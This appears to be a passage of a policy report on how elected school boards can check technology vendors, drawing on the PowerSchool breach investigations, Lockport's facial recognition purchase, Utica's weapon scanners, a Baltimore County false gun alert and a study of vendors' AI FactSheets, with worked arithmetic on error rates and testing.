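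The auditors were outside firms, but PowerSchool hired them and decided what they examined. McLeod points out that a company naturally chooses the scope, because it knows its own systems best and pays for the work. Such audits fall short of an independent check. Still, a school board member without technical training could have asked which routes into the students' records the auditors had tested. The answer would have shown that two of the three reports left out the route that technicians used every day.

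The commissioners also received different accounts of the "always on" setting. PowerSchool told Bains that it was off by default and that boards had switched it on. Bains accepted this and urged the boards to be more diligent. PowerSchool told McLeod that the setting was on for the first 30 days after installation and then went off unless the customer changed it. Several Alberta boards that ran their own servers said it had been permanently on, and some of their staff had not known it existed. McLeod considered it very unlikely that so many customers had all chosen to keep it on.

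The disagreement matters more for assigning blame than for preventing breaches. According to PowerSchool, Ontario institutions that had the setting turned off were unaffected. Turning it off would have protected a board better than reading all the audits, and the only inconvenience would have been turning it on again for repairs. But a board could not turn off a setting it had never heard of. A useful contract term would require the vendor to list, once a year, every setting that lets its employees reach the data and whether each is on.

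One Alberta school division lost data after it had stopped being a customer. It ended its contract in 2021, noticed in July 2022 that its database was still online, and asked PowerSchool to remove it. Two weeks later the company confirmed that it had. When the breach notice arrived in January 2025, an employee opened the old web address and could still get in. Prairie Spirit, a school division in Saskatchewan, had a similar experience. Anyone can check this by visiting the web address, but one visit might not be enough, because the division suspected that PowerSchool had taken its database down and later restored it.

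### What elected trustees left to staff

Canadians call elected school board members trustees. Neither commissioner examined trustees separately from paid staff or recorded what they asked before the breach, so responsibility can only be divided according to who normally does which job. Ontario law makes the "head" of a public body responsible for protecting its records. A school board's head is its trustees, unless they have designated someone else.

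Most of the failures the commissioners describe were staff failures. Staff left the remote setting on and did not collect the audit reports. In five Ontario institutions, administrative employees had typed social insurance numbers into the database without authority. Eighteen of the 21 institutions relied on PowerSchool to inform the police, but the company had reported the crime only to American agencies.

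Trustees adopt policies and can require staff to report on a fixed date, so they are partly responsible for the missing rules on vendors and the lack of regular reports on whether PowerSchool was keeping its promises. In 2023, a trustee without technical help could have asked what year the PowerSchool contract dated from, whether anyone had signed it, how old the oldest student record was, and what the board would do if the company were hacked. One Ontario institution had no breach plan.

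A trustee who asked staff about security would probably have been reassured. Most of the Ontario institutions told Bains they had concluded from PowerSchool's public statements that it "must have demonstrated" reasonable protection to its auditors, and staff who believed this would have repeated it in good faith. To test such an answer, a trustee has to ask for the audit report. PowerSchool might have refused, as it later did, but a refusal would at least have shown that the board could not use its contractual right.

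One Alberta school body objected that McLeod was judging with hindsight and demanding perfection when the law requires only reasonable measures. The objection has some force about the portal, because even a careful customer might not have discovered that technicians could log in with only a password. It is weaker about the missing policies and the 60-year-old records, because a board could have discovered both problems by checking its own files.

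Official letters can also give trustees the wrong impression. In August 2025 the Alberta commissioner's office told the Calgary Board of Education that it had taken reasonable steps to manage the breach, according to LiveWire Calgary's *CBE has done enough to combat data breach* (2025). In November McLeod found that all 33 bodies, including Calgary's, had failed in their duty to protect the data. The August decision covered Calgary's response to the theft, while the November finding covered what it had done beforehand. A trustee who heard only about the August decision might have thought the matter was closed.

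### York Region's attendance system

Ontario's commissioner had warned a school board about the same weakness four years earlier. The York Region District School Board, north of Toronto, has about 125,000 students and had begun using Edsby, an online service from CoreFour, to record attendance. A parent complained that the board had put his child's name, picture and class on the service without his consent. He also found a security flaw that let him see other students' profile pictures. In January 2019 he sent the principal four of those pictures, saying he had the families' permission.

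The Ontario IPC's *Privacy Complaint MC18-48* (2021) rejects most of his complaint. The board did not need his consent because the law requires it to track attendance, and the investigator judged its contract with CoreFour reasonable. But the board could not show that it had adequately overseen security, and it lacked reasonable measures to prevent the flaw he found. The Ontario IPC's statement on the case, *IPC concludes investigation into school board’s use of cloud-based data service*, reminded boards that a strong contract needs matching oversight.

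York Region did more than most buyers. It put Edsby through a privacy and security questionnaire and hired an outside firm, which judged in February 2018 that the controls were appropriate. Because the board commissioned the review itself, this was close to an independent check. Less than a year later, a parent got past those controls. Either the reviewers missed the flaw or it appeared after they finished. In both cases the remedy is to test again, because online software changes after a board approves it, as the AI features in San Diego's programs did.

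The parent was able to act as a fire alarm, in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, because the pictures appeared on a website he used. Parents could not see PowerSource, so only an inspection could have found its faults in time.

York Region was also one of the 20 boards in the 2025 investigation. Bains did not name the boards that lacked monitoring, so it is unclear how much York Region had improved. Her finding came four years after the commissioner had published detailed advice on monitoring.

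### What followed the findings

Bains made 14 recommendations. The boards should allow remote access only for as long as a repair takes, renegotiate their contracts or add missing terms, collect yearly evidence that PowerSchool is complying, and enforce the contract if it is not. They should also delete old records and stop collecting health card and social insurance numbers. She gave them six months, until mid-May 2026, to send the commissioner proof of compliance or a progress report.

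McLeod made 22 recommendations: 13 for PowerSchool, six for the school bodies and three for the provincial government. She wanted permanent remote access turned off within 60 days, vendor policies and standard contract language within six months, and a new PowerSchool contract drafted within eight. She also asked the company to report to each customer at least once a year on its security measures and highlight any changes, which would give trustees a regular occasion to follow up.

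Boards send proof of compliance to the commissioners, but neither report requires them to publish it or show it to trustees, so there is little public evidence of compliance. In *KPDSB Responds to PowerSchool Breach Final Report* (2025), Keewatin-Patricia District School Board told families that it was updating its agreements and improving how it monitors technology companies, which is a statement of intent. Trustees elsewhere could learn more by asking staff to put their board's reply to the commissioner on a public agenda.

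PowerSchool says it has removed the "always on" option and now requires multi-factor authentication for its own technicians. Bains asked for the revised policies and received one, with limited changes. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) published the company's commitments to the federal regulator in a letter stating that PowerSchool admits no wrongdoing. The federal commissioner then ended the investigation, and the company promised an independent security assessment by March 2026, according to CP24's *GTA school boards did not have reasonable measures* (2025). Bains advised boards to insist on seeing what PowerSchool gives the federal office.

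In May 2026 Kerry Hatfield, the information and privacy commissioner for Newfoundland and Labrador, reported on the breach in that province, where every school uses PowerSchool. It reached student records from as far back as 1995 and included 244,917 health plan numbers, which the province had no authority to collect. According to the Newfoundland and Labrador OIPC's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026), the contract had weaknesses, but the main problem was that PowerSchool did not keep its commitments and the buyer had no adequate way to check. In *Provincial Government Responds to Release*, the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador promises to review all the data in PowerSchool, update the deletion schedule and add security controls.

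In that province, the education department, not a lay board, was the buyer. It had professional staff and a single contract for all the schools, yet it failed in the same way as the boards in Ontario and Alberta. Lay membership therefore cannot fully explain the failure.

### Bargaining together

Both commissioners want governments to help boards buy technology. The Alberta OIPC's *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025) calls on the provinces to use their purchasing power to strengthen the boards' position and to give them technical help in assessing vendors. Patricia Kosseim, Ontario's commissioner, asked boards to negotiate together and the larger ones to share their analyses of audit reports with the rest. CJME, a Saskatchewan radio station, reported that Hatfield made a similar appeal to smaller jurisdictions.

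One board had told McLeod it needed the help because it had neither the technical capacity nor the legal authority to inspect a vendor's systems. Another pointed out that PowerSchool has about 18,000 customers, so a single board can't expect it to change its terms. McLeod agreed that boards mostly have to sign standard contracts, often written for American law, or go without the software.

A vendor loses more by breaking a promise when boards bargain jointly. Suppose PowerSchool saves $1 million by leaving an old portal without multi-factor authentication, and loses $200,000 if a board discovers this and leaves. By the rule for overstated claims, neglect is profitable unless the chance of discovery exceeds 1/1.2, or 83 percent. If 20 boards would leave together, the loss is $4 million and the threshold falls to 20 percent, because the loss grows with the number of boards while the saving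 stays the same.

The threat works only if the boards can leave. One Alberta body told McLeod that PowerSchool is the only system with which large boards can send the province the data it requires. New York City's school panel extended a PowerSchool contract even after a breach at the company exposed the city's students' records. A province sets the reporting requirements and could rewrite them so that competing products qualify, which boards cannot do.

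Governments can also act against the vendor directly. The US Federal Trade Commission issued an order against Illuminate Education over a breach affecting 10.1 million students, according to GovTech's *FTC Orders Illuminate to Improve Security, Limit Data Retention* (2026).

Newfoundland and Labrador shows the limit of joint buying. A single purchaser for the whole province had the combined bargaining power of its schools, but still did not check whether PowerSchool was complying. Ontario's education ministry, one of the bodies that Kosseim wants to lead the sector, was among the 21 institutions that Bains faulted. McLeod's proposal addresses this better than a shared contract alone, because she asks the government to pay for evaluating products and for monitoring each vendor throughout the contract.

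### A contract that other districts can join

American school districts already share contract terms. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, an alliance of districts and state organizations, publishes a standard contract called the National Data Privacy Agreement. One district signs it with a vendor. If the vendor also signs an attached offer, any other district in the state can accept the same terms by signing, without negotiating. San Francisco did something similar when it adopted the privacy terms that OpenAI had accepted in San Bernardino.

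The 2020 version keeps student data under the district's control, lets the vendor use it only to provide the service, and forbids selling it or using it for targeted advertising. The vendor must delete the data on request, and the district may audit the vendor's security once a year. These are sound terms, and a district without its own lawyer gets them for free. But a small district usually has nobody to do the audit. The vendor must also report a breach within 72 hours of confirming it, but PowerSchool's defense in Alberta was that it had needed ten days to confirm what had happened.

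The agreement applies to AI companies as it does to any other vendor that holds student data. It could have given Los Angeles grounds to act if AllHere sent children's records where it should not have. But it doesn't cover how often a system is wrong or which students its errors affect, so a district could sign it with the maker of an essay grader and learn nothing about the grader's errors. It also allows vendors to use data stripped of identifying details to develop their products, which a company might take as permission to train a model. A district that objects has to add a clause forbidding it.

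The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), a policy memo by J.B. Branch, proposes that states fill this gap. It has six parts:

- statewide rules for buying AI;
- a written assessment of the likely effects of any high-risk system before a district uses it;
- a ban or strict limits on predictive policing and similar analytics in schools;
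- continued monitoring of performance, with a procedure for incidents;
- state programs that give districts technical help and hold vendors to account;
- training for superintendents and senior administrators.

The second and fourth parts cover errors, which the data agreements leave out. The fifth would give a small board someone to ask who does not work for the vendor. The training is for the people who recommend contracts, not the board members who vote on them. That would widen the knowledge gap between a superintendent and the board unless the state also trained members or sent them its assessments directly. Branch also presents as fact that the Los Angeles chatbot company misused student data, which a former engineer alleged but no public body has confirmed.

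### What small districts save

Small districts have the most to gain from shared vetting, because reviewing a vendor costs about the same however many students the buyer has. Suppose a specialist needs 80 hours at $100 an hour, or $8,000, to review one vendor, and a district of 2,000 students has 50 vendors that hold student records. Reviewing them all would cost $400,000, or $200 a student, which no district of that size would pay. If 100 such districts used the same 50 vendors and split the cost, each would pay $4,000, or $2 a student.

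But districts do not all use the same vendors. If the group shares only half of the 50 vendors, each district pays $2,000 for its share of those reviews and would still have to pay $200,000 to review the rest. Pooling therefore works well for a company like PowerSchool but hardly at all for custom software like the Los Angeles chatbot, which no other district was using. For such products, a state could, for instance, lend a district a reviewer before it signs a contract.

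Someone also has to pay for the first review. If a large board shares its analysis freely, as Kosseim asks, every other board does better by waiting for it, and the large board's trustees may wonder why their taxpayers are funding the work. This is a reason for the province or state to pay instead.

Sharing reviews of AI systems produces better evidence and lowers the cost. In San Diego, regrading a random sample of 59 essays would probably turn up at least one error if the grader misjudged 5 percent of essays, but the sample would be too small to measure the error rate closely. If ten districts using the same version of a grader each regraded 59 essays and combined the results, they could estimate an error rate of about 5 percent to within two percentage points. If one essay in ten came from a student still learning English, the combined sample would include about 59 of those essays, enough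 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error if the grader misjudged one in 20 of them. A small board could not produce that evidence alone at a reasonable cost.

Shared vetting can also spread a mistake. If a state's reviewers overlook a support portal, as PowerSchool's auditors did, every district that relies on their review is exposed. Trustees may also assume that a product's approval settles questions the reviewers never considered, such as whether teachers should let software suggest grades.

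## Lockport and Utica: school security systems sold on accuracy claims

Two school districts in upstate New York bought AI security systems based on accuracy claims that their elected boards had no way to judge. Lockport, a city of 20,000 near Niagara Falls, put facial recognition in all eight of its schools, switched it on in January 2020 and stopped using it later that year. Utica spent $3.7 million on weapon scanners in 2022 and decided to replace them after a student stabbed a classmate with a knife that the scanners had apparently missed. Many security questions about a student database have a yes or no answer, but to judge a scanner, a board needs to know how often it raises a false alarm and how often it misses a weapon.

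### The adviser who also worked for the seller

Lockport's board took advice from Tony Olivo, a former US marshal and a partner in the security firm Corporate Screening and Investigative Group. The district's insurance broker introduced him in the winter after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting, according to the timeline in Lockport City School District's *Smart Schools Project*, and a committee of the board accepted his offer of a free risk assessment. In November 2014 New York voters approved $2 billion for school technology. The district put $3.8 million of its share, about $4.3 million, toward the security concerns that Olivo's firm had identified.

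In July 2015 Olivo's firm and SN Technologies, a Canadian software company, tested SN's face and gun recognition software at Lockport High School. Eleven months later Olivo, now the board's consultant on choosing a system, gave vendors four days to say what they could offer. He told the district that other companies needed more time or would cost too much. Governing's *Lockport Schools Facial Recognition Bid Was Legal* reports that state auditors later found the district had no written proof of this.

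In June 2017 the board's audit committee approved a year of SN Technologies' AEGIS software for the high school. The district sent the $95,750 purchase order to Olivo's firm, which SN Technologies' website listed as a partner. That August the district asked for proposals for the hardware and allowed one day for replies, and only SN Technologies replied. In February 2018 the board voted to require every bidder for the other schools' equipment to use AEGIS. The board stated in its resolution that the district had chosen the software competitively, a claim the auditors called "inaccurate and misleading."

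The auditors found no breach of the law, because the district did not have to seek bids for the software. In their reply, the superintendent and the board president defended the 2018 decision by saying that AEGIS was already running at the high school and staff were satisfied with it. They were thus justifying a much larger purchase by an earlier one of less than $100,000, made without competition.

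Mackie (2020), in *Facial recognition in Lockport schools*, quotes Olivo as denying that he earned a commission on the sale and saying, "I'm compensated as a consultant by SN Tech." A consultant's fee gives an adviser less reason than a commission to push a particular sale, but a company is unlikely to keep paying someone who steers districts to its rivals. Olivo may well have believed that AEGIS was the best product. But by Lupia's test of common interests, the board had reason to discount his advice, because its own files showed that the firm that had advised it was also the firm on the purchase order.

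A board can protect itself by asking all advisers to list in writing who else pays them, and by barring their firms from earning money from the products they recommend. It can also appoint advisers who have nothing to sell, as Oakland's city council has done.

The installer, Ferguson Electric, could not help the board either. Its invoice to Lockport included $1,405,770 for the software, but one of its principals told the Buffalo News that the firm was "relying on the manufacturer's engineers to set our expectations." Schwarz (2020) points out in *Affidavit of Daniel Schwarz*, a sworn statement for the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), that the district had no contract with SN Technologies for the software and so could not enforce its terms.

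Before a district could spend the money, the state required its board to approve a preliminary plan, post it online for at least 30 days and hold a hearing. Utica City School District's *Smart Schools Investment Plan* (2024) lists these steps as checkboxes. Lockport held its hearing on a weekday afternoon in August 2016, and no member of the public spoke.

### What the accuracy figures meant

AEGIS detected faces in images from 300 cameras and turned each face into a set of measurements. It compared these with photographs of people the district wanted to keep out, such as sex offenders and suspended staff. If a face was similar enough to one in the photographs, the software raised an alert. A false match, in which the software mistakes one person for another, causes a false alarm.

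In August 2019 SN Technologies, citing tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, told the district that its software falsely matched Black men twice as often as white men and Black women ten times as often. In October the accounting firm Freed Maxick compared the company's presentation with NIST's report and found that NIST's figures were four times and 16 times. SN Technologies had paid for the review, but the accountants still reported the discrepancy. They checked only whether the company had copied the published numbers correctly and did not test AEGIS itself.

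The district also had a warning from an independent source. Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist who oversaw the tests, told Vice that the agency had never tested an algorithm matching the company's description, and that he had explained this in 2019 to a lawyer representing the district. The board went ahead, but Vice does not report whether the lawyer had told it about the warning.

KC Flynn, the chief executive of SN Technologies, denied misleading anyone. He said the accountants had verified that AEGIS was more than 99.9 percent accurate regardless of race or gender. Software can be that accurate and still have a large racial gap in its errors. A program that falsely matches one white man in 100,000 and 16 Black women in 100,000 is more than 99.9 percent accurate for both groups, but it makes the mistake 16 times as often for Black women. A board that hears an accuracy percentage should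 ask for the number of errors in each group.

The district told the state more specifically that AEGIS alerts would be right 124 times out of 125 for white men, 99 out of 100 for Black men and 49 out of 50 for women. Any board member could have checked this with simple arithmetic. Mackie reports that in one NIST test, the algorithm behind AEGIS wrongly matched about one in 10,000 images of white men. If the cameras recorded 10,000 faces a day and the software did as well on all of them as on white men's, it would raise about one false alarm a day. For 124 alerts out of 125 to be right, about 124 people on the banned list would have to walk into Lockport's schools each day.

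The NIST figures are only a rough guide, because the agency used mugshots and Lockport used security cameras. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more banned people. The size of the gap between groups also depends on the test. In the one Mackie describes, the error rate was about three times as high for Black men as for white men, and about ten times as high for Black women, which is closer to the company's figures than to the accountants'. The district's claim about alerts still fails, because banned visitors are rare.

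AEGIS was also supposed to spot guns, but only in plain view. Emails obtained by Vice show the company training it to recognize broom handles, which it had mistaken for guns. The district relied on human review to deal with false alarms. Two people had to confirm a face, but only one had to confirm a gun, and that confirmation automatically alerted the police.

### From state review to state ban

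New York's education department asked Lockport in June 2018 to wait while it examined the plan. NYCLU's *Verified Petition* (2020) gives the fullest account, but it is a complaint on behalf of two parents who sued the department, so it presents one side's view of the letters it quotes. In December 2018 the department rejected the district's risk assessment, partly because whoever wrote it had not understood that images of students are personal information. *New York State Halts District's Plans To Install Facial-Recognition Software* (Klein, 2019) reports that the department halted a trial run in June 2019.

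The district then removed students from the database and declared that AEGIS created no student data. The department accepted this on November 27, 2019, subject to three changes to the written policy (Buffalo Toronto Public Media, 2019). Two months later, the superintendent wrote to a state legislator that the system did keep biometric data whenever it raised an alert.

The department spent 18 months asking about privacy, and in that time nobody had to show that the system would make a school safer. The main condition for approval made a safety benefit less likely, because it meant AEGIS could no longer recognize a student as a threat. Current students commit most school shootings, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, pointed out to Mackie. There was also reason to doubt that the district could protect the data. When the NYCLU asked for records, the district sent it passwords and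 private student files, according to Coyle's *We asked for answers on facial recognition in schools. Our questions remain*.

The state legislature asked broader questions. A law signed in December 2020 barred schools from buying or using biometric technology, which identifies people by their bodies, until at least July 2022. The ban would continue until the education commissioner lifted it, which she could not do before the state's technology office had published a study. New York State Senate's *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools* lists 12 topics for the study, including how well the technology protects students, whether false matches differ by race, sex and age, and how to audit a vendor's data. A district the size of Lockport could hardly have paid for such a study. By the time the law passed, Renee Cheatham, one of the parents who had sued, was on Lockport's school board.

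In an August 2023 report, the technology office concluded that the risks of facial recognition in schools may outweigh the benefits, citing false matches, data breaches and the effect of constant surveillance on students (Foss, 2023, *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings*). Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association objected that the report relied on outdated research and that racial differences in accuracy were "mostly a solved problem." Parker speaks for the companies that sell the technology, but the software did improve during those years, and he may be right on this point.

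His objection does not address the second reason for the ban that followed. On September 27, 2023, Commissioner Betty Rosa prohibited schools from buying or using facial recognition. Her order (New York State Education Department, 2023) cited the higher rates of false matches and the lack of evidence that the technology had helped prevent violence in real schools. She left decisions about fingerprint readers and other biometric tools to local districts, which must consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and the views of parents.

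Lockport's website describes the order as lifting the ban on biometric technologies. The order did lift the ban on fingerprint readers, but not on the one biometric system Lockport bought. By April 2022 the state had reimbursed the district about $3.1 million for the project.

### Utica's weapon scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells a scanner that people walk through without emptying their pockets. *Scanner Sees Guns, Misses Knives* explains that sensors in two pillars use very low-frequency radio waves, which a metal object disturbs in a way that depends on its size, shape and material. An ordinary metal detector responds to almost any metal, but Evolv's software is designed to distinguish weapons from items such as laptops and keys. When it classifies an object as a weapon, a screen shows a guard a box over the place where the person is carrying it. Small weapons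 are hard to identify because a folding knife contains little more metal than the things every student carries.

Utica's elected board voted in May 2022 to put the scanners in all 13 of its school buildings. 96.1 The Eagle's *Utica Schools Will Phase out New $3 Million Weapons Detector* reports that Bruce Karam, then the superintendent, had told a board meeting that the scanners would stop all weapons from entering the schools. On October 31, about two months into the school year, a student at Proctor High School stabbed another student, Ehni Ler Htoo, who later sued Evolv.

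Brian Nolan, the acting superintendent, announced that the district would phase out the scanners and use metal detectors and wands instead. He said the scanners suited stadiums, where the fear is of a gun and mass casualties. Schools also have to stop knives. Nolan told Louisville Public Media (2023) that the scanner was good at finding assault rifles and machetes but had twice missed the service weapon on a state trooper's hip as he walked through. He also said Evolv had not been forthcoming about knives. Evolv says it has been open with school districts about the limits of its system.

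Karam's claim was at least easy to check, because a single miss would disprove "all weapons." The trooper disproved it by accident in a few seconds. If the district had asked him to walk through before the vote, the test would have cost nothing and could have saved most of the $3.7 million.

Other boards did not learn much from Utica. Louisville's school board was considering the same scanners when the local public radio station published Nolan's account in May 2023. Board member Linda Duncan was impressed that schools in Charlotte, North Carolina, had found far fewer guns since installing the scanners. In July one member warned that the devices were flawed, but Louisville Public Media reports that no other member spoke before the board approved the contract.

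Duncan had sensibly asked another buyer instead of relying on the vendor. But the number of guns found may fall because students are bringing fewer guns or because the scanners are missing more of them, and a board can't tell which from the count alone.

### Reading the numbers from the New York subway

New York City tested Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. Police made 2,749 scans, which set off 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, according to CBS News and ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. A board could work out for itself from these figures that about 4% of scans were false alarms.

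The 4.3 percent rate that the police published (118 out of 2,749) is the share of people the scanner stops by mistake. At that rate, guards at a school of 1,000 students would search about 43 innocent students every morning. The real figure could well be higher, since nearly every student carries a bag full of electronics.

A guard also wants to know how likely an alert is to mean a weapon. If the scanner flagged all 12 knives, it raised 130 alerts, of which 12, or about 9 percent, were real. An opinion piece published by Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, gives the false positive rate as 90 percent because it divides the 118 false alarms by the 130 alerts. Dividing them by all scans gives a much lower figure, which is also correct and also called the false positive rate. A vendor will naturally quote the lower figure and an opponent the higher one, so a board member should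 ask whether the rate is a percentage of scans or of alerts.

The share of alerts that are real also depends on how many people carry weapons, so it can be lower in a school even if the scanner is as accurate as it was in the subway. Suppose one student in a school of 1,000 brings a knife each day and the scanner catches half of the knives. Over two days, guards would find one knife and search about 86 students who had none. After a few weeks, even a conscientious guard would start to wave people through.

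Nobody can calculate from the police figures how many weapons the scanners missed. They passed 2,619 people without an alert, and the police had no reason to search them. If none of those people had a knife, the scanners found every knife. If 12 did, the scanners found half, and if 108 did, they found one in ten. The published results would be the same in all three cases. The absence of guns is just as hard to interpret, because a rider with a gun could refuse the scan or use another entrance, and the police did not say how many riders refused.

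### Testing with planted weapons

Measuring a scanner's misses requires knowing who is carrying a weapon, so the test is to send people through with weapons on purpose and count how many get past. Even a small test can be useful. If a scanner misses half of all knives, it has a 3 percent chance (0.5⁵) of catching five in a row, so five passes would very probably expose the problem. A board that wants more assurance can run a larger test, using the same arithmetic as for San Diego's essays. If the scanner catches all of 59 knives, the board can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent.

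Test passes have to differ from one another. The trooper carried the same gun in the same place both times, so his second pass added little. Had the two passes been independent, a scanner that found 95 percent of handguns would have missed both only once in 400 attempts, and the two misses would have been much stronger evidence against it. Testers should vary the weapon, the place on the body and what else is in the bag. They should also count knives and guns separately, because an average of the two could hide the weakness that mattered in Utica.

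The board also needs to hold the sensitivity setting constant. In 2023 Evolv introduced settings meant to catch more knives. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, alleges that these caused more false alarms and that schools needed more staff to handle them, according to BABL AI's *FTC Settles with Evolv Technologies Over False AI Security Claims*. A vendor could raise the sensitivity to pass the test, then lower it for the first day of school to reduce false alarms, without faking either result. Testers should use the everyday setting and count false alarms among ordinary students on the same mornings.

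The remaining choice is who runs the test. Lockport's only trial before the purchase was run in July 2015 by the company that made the software and the firm that later sold it to the district. They consulted the local police, but the people choosing the guns and camera angles wanted the test to succeed. An independent test would leave those choices to someone else, such as a neighboring police department using disabled weapons. Evolv would have little reason to object, since it says it has always encouraged customers to test its products independently (Evolv, 2024).

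### The Federal Trade Commission and the right to cancel

The FTC sued Evolv in federal court on November 26, 2024, and filed a settlement the company had already signed (FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, 2024). The FTC alleged that Evolv had made false or unsupported claims that its scanners detected all weapons, ignored harmless items and did both better than metal detectors. The settlement forbids unsupported claims of this kind. It also gave certain school customers, whose contracts with Evolv generally lock them in for several years, 60 days to cancel.

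Evolv stressed that the FTC had challenged only its past marketing, not the core efficacy of its products. The company has a point about what the case covered. A trade regulator asks whether a seller had evidence for its claims, not how many knives a scanner misses, so a board that read the whole settlement still would not know the miss rate. The FTC also acted late, more than two years after the stabbing in Utica. The threat of FTC action matters mostly for future vendors, because buyers need fewer checks of their own when sellers face a credible penalty for false claims.

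Few schools took the offer. Evolv announced in 2025 that 92 percent of eligible customers had chosen to stay. The company can fairly cite this as a sign of satisfaction, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because schools, like Charlotte's with its count of guns, do not see the weapons that the scanners miss. Canceling also meant that a district would eventually have to pay for something else or tell parents that it was taking weapon detection away from the doors. By Evolv's account, every customer that canceled asked to keep its scanners until the end of the 2024–25 school year, so none had to replace them at once.

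Future buyers cannot count on a similar offer. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak backed the rest of the settlement but argued that the FTC had no authority to give customers a right to cancel, citing a Supreme Court decision that limits the agency's remedies. Her fellow Republican Andrew Ferguson disagreed, according to Mondaq's *The Dueling Views of FTC Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak*. A district can secure the same right itself by writing it into the contract. The contract would include the vendor's accuracy claims as terms and let the district cancel without charge if a test with planted weapons showed that they were false.

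### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

Camera-based gun detection, the less noticed half of Lockport's system, is now used across whole school districts. In Baltimore County, Maryland, Omnilert has analyzed images from more than 7,000 school cameras since 2023, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. On the evening of October 20, 2025, its software flagged Taki Allen, a Kenwood High School student waiting outside with friends after football practice. Police found an empty bag of Doritos. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers had pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

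Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. Omnilert raised the alert at 7:04 p.m. Two school safety officials and a police official reviewed and canceled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who did not know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

Lockport, too, had offered human reviewers as its protection against mistakes. Here the reviewers did their job within two minutes, but the system also sends alerts and cancellations to principals and other staff for their information, and the principal acted on the alert without knowing that the matter was closed. Better software would have made this rarer, but it can happen with any system that sends raw alerts to people outside the review. A lay member could have found the weakness beforehand by asking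 staff to list everyone who receives an alert and what each of them is supposed to do with it.

The first elected officials to act publicly were members of the county council, which does not run the schools. Councilman Julian Jones, a former fire chief and candidate for county executive, called for a review of the school system's procedures, as did his colleague Izzy Patoka. Eight days after the incident, the schools, the police and Jones issued a joint statement. Jones commended both agencies for their response and said they had gone over the events with him. The schools promised to retrain staff.

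The council got an answer quickly, and retraining probably does address that night's mistake. But the two agencies had reviewed their own conduct, and the councilman who had demanded the review put his name on the statement announcing its results. Neither the timeline nor the promised retraining deals with how often the software is wrong.

In neighboring Baltimore City, which has a separate government, Councilman Mark Conway went further and announced a resolution for hearings on how public agencies buy AI surveillance and whether it works, after citing false alarms and misses, ArcaMax reported. The city had committed $5.5 million to Evolv.

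Hearings of that kind depend on figures. Baltimore County's schools should already have some of them, because their staff decide whether to confirm or cancel each alert. A board member could ask for a monthly table of alerts, cancellations, real guns, and the times police came after staff had canceled. Counting missed guns would again require a deliberate test, in which an officer holds a training gun in front of a sample of the 7,000 cameras while the school is empty and after the precinct has been warned.

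## What vendors' disclosure forms and dashboards tell buyers: the evidence

A written answer from the manufacturer about which knives its scanners would miss would have helped Utica's board. Since 2024, American governments have had a standard form for getting such answers, the AI FactSheet, which vendors fill in to describe their own products.

### The AI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form for vendors, began in San José, California, where vendors hesitated to tell city staff how their products used data. According to *Government AI Coalition*, the coalition's web page on its history, the staff found that other agencies had the same trouble and held a first meeting with about 50 of them in November 2023. The coalition published the form in March 2024. It has open questions, most of which a board member might ask, about what data trained the system, how the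 vendor tested it, how well it performs, what biases it has and when it performs badly.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is the first empirical study of vendors' answers. It draws on 39 forms, each with 23 questions, that vendors had completed by October 2025, and on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms on four topics, using a Center for Democracy and Technology scale that runs from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (detailed information).

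Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and ten the middle one. No vendor earned the top score on testing. Twenty-one reported no results, including 18 that named a performance measure but gave no number for it. Others gave a number, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing," without describing the test. None used a public test dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

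Some vendors answered the performance question with marketing figures. One reported that its product cut the time needed to write a report by 70 to 90 percent, but not how many of the reports were wrong. The maker of an office chatbot was more helpful, reporting that 79.5 percent of the chatbot's answers were correct and to the point, against a target of 90 percent. The vendor earned only a middle score because it did not explain its method, but a lay reader can still learn from the figure that about one answer in five is wrong or off the point.

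### Why vendors hold back

Vendors expect competitors to read whatever they write to a government, because public records laws let anyone request it. One told the researchers that an answer "could get right into your competitor's hands." Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge." Small firms without lawyers worried most about the legal side.

Many vendors also treat the form as advertising. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms that agencies can browse, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Vendors must submit a form to join the coalition, but they have little reason to list their products' faults. Other vendors do not have the information to disclose. For example, a company that builds its chatbot on a model like GPT-4 cannot find out what data the developer used to train that model.

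These reasons justify some gaps better than others. The chatbot company cannot describe GPT-4's training data, but it can test its own chatbot. A vendor can also disclose an error rate without revealing its method, which may be a trade secret. Yet according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), when one public agency was trying to compare bidders for a contract, a translation software vendor refused to say how accurate its translations were, calling the figure proprietary.

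The coalition does little to correct weak answers. It mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate or technically sound, and leaves each government to interpret them. One form includes the phrase "high accuracy," which satisfies a completeness check as well as a test report would. A board member can conclude from a FactSheet on file only that the vendor filled it in.

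### The case for keeping the form

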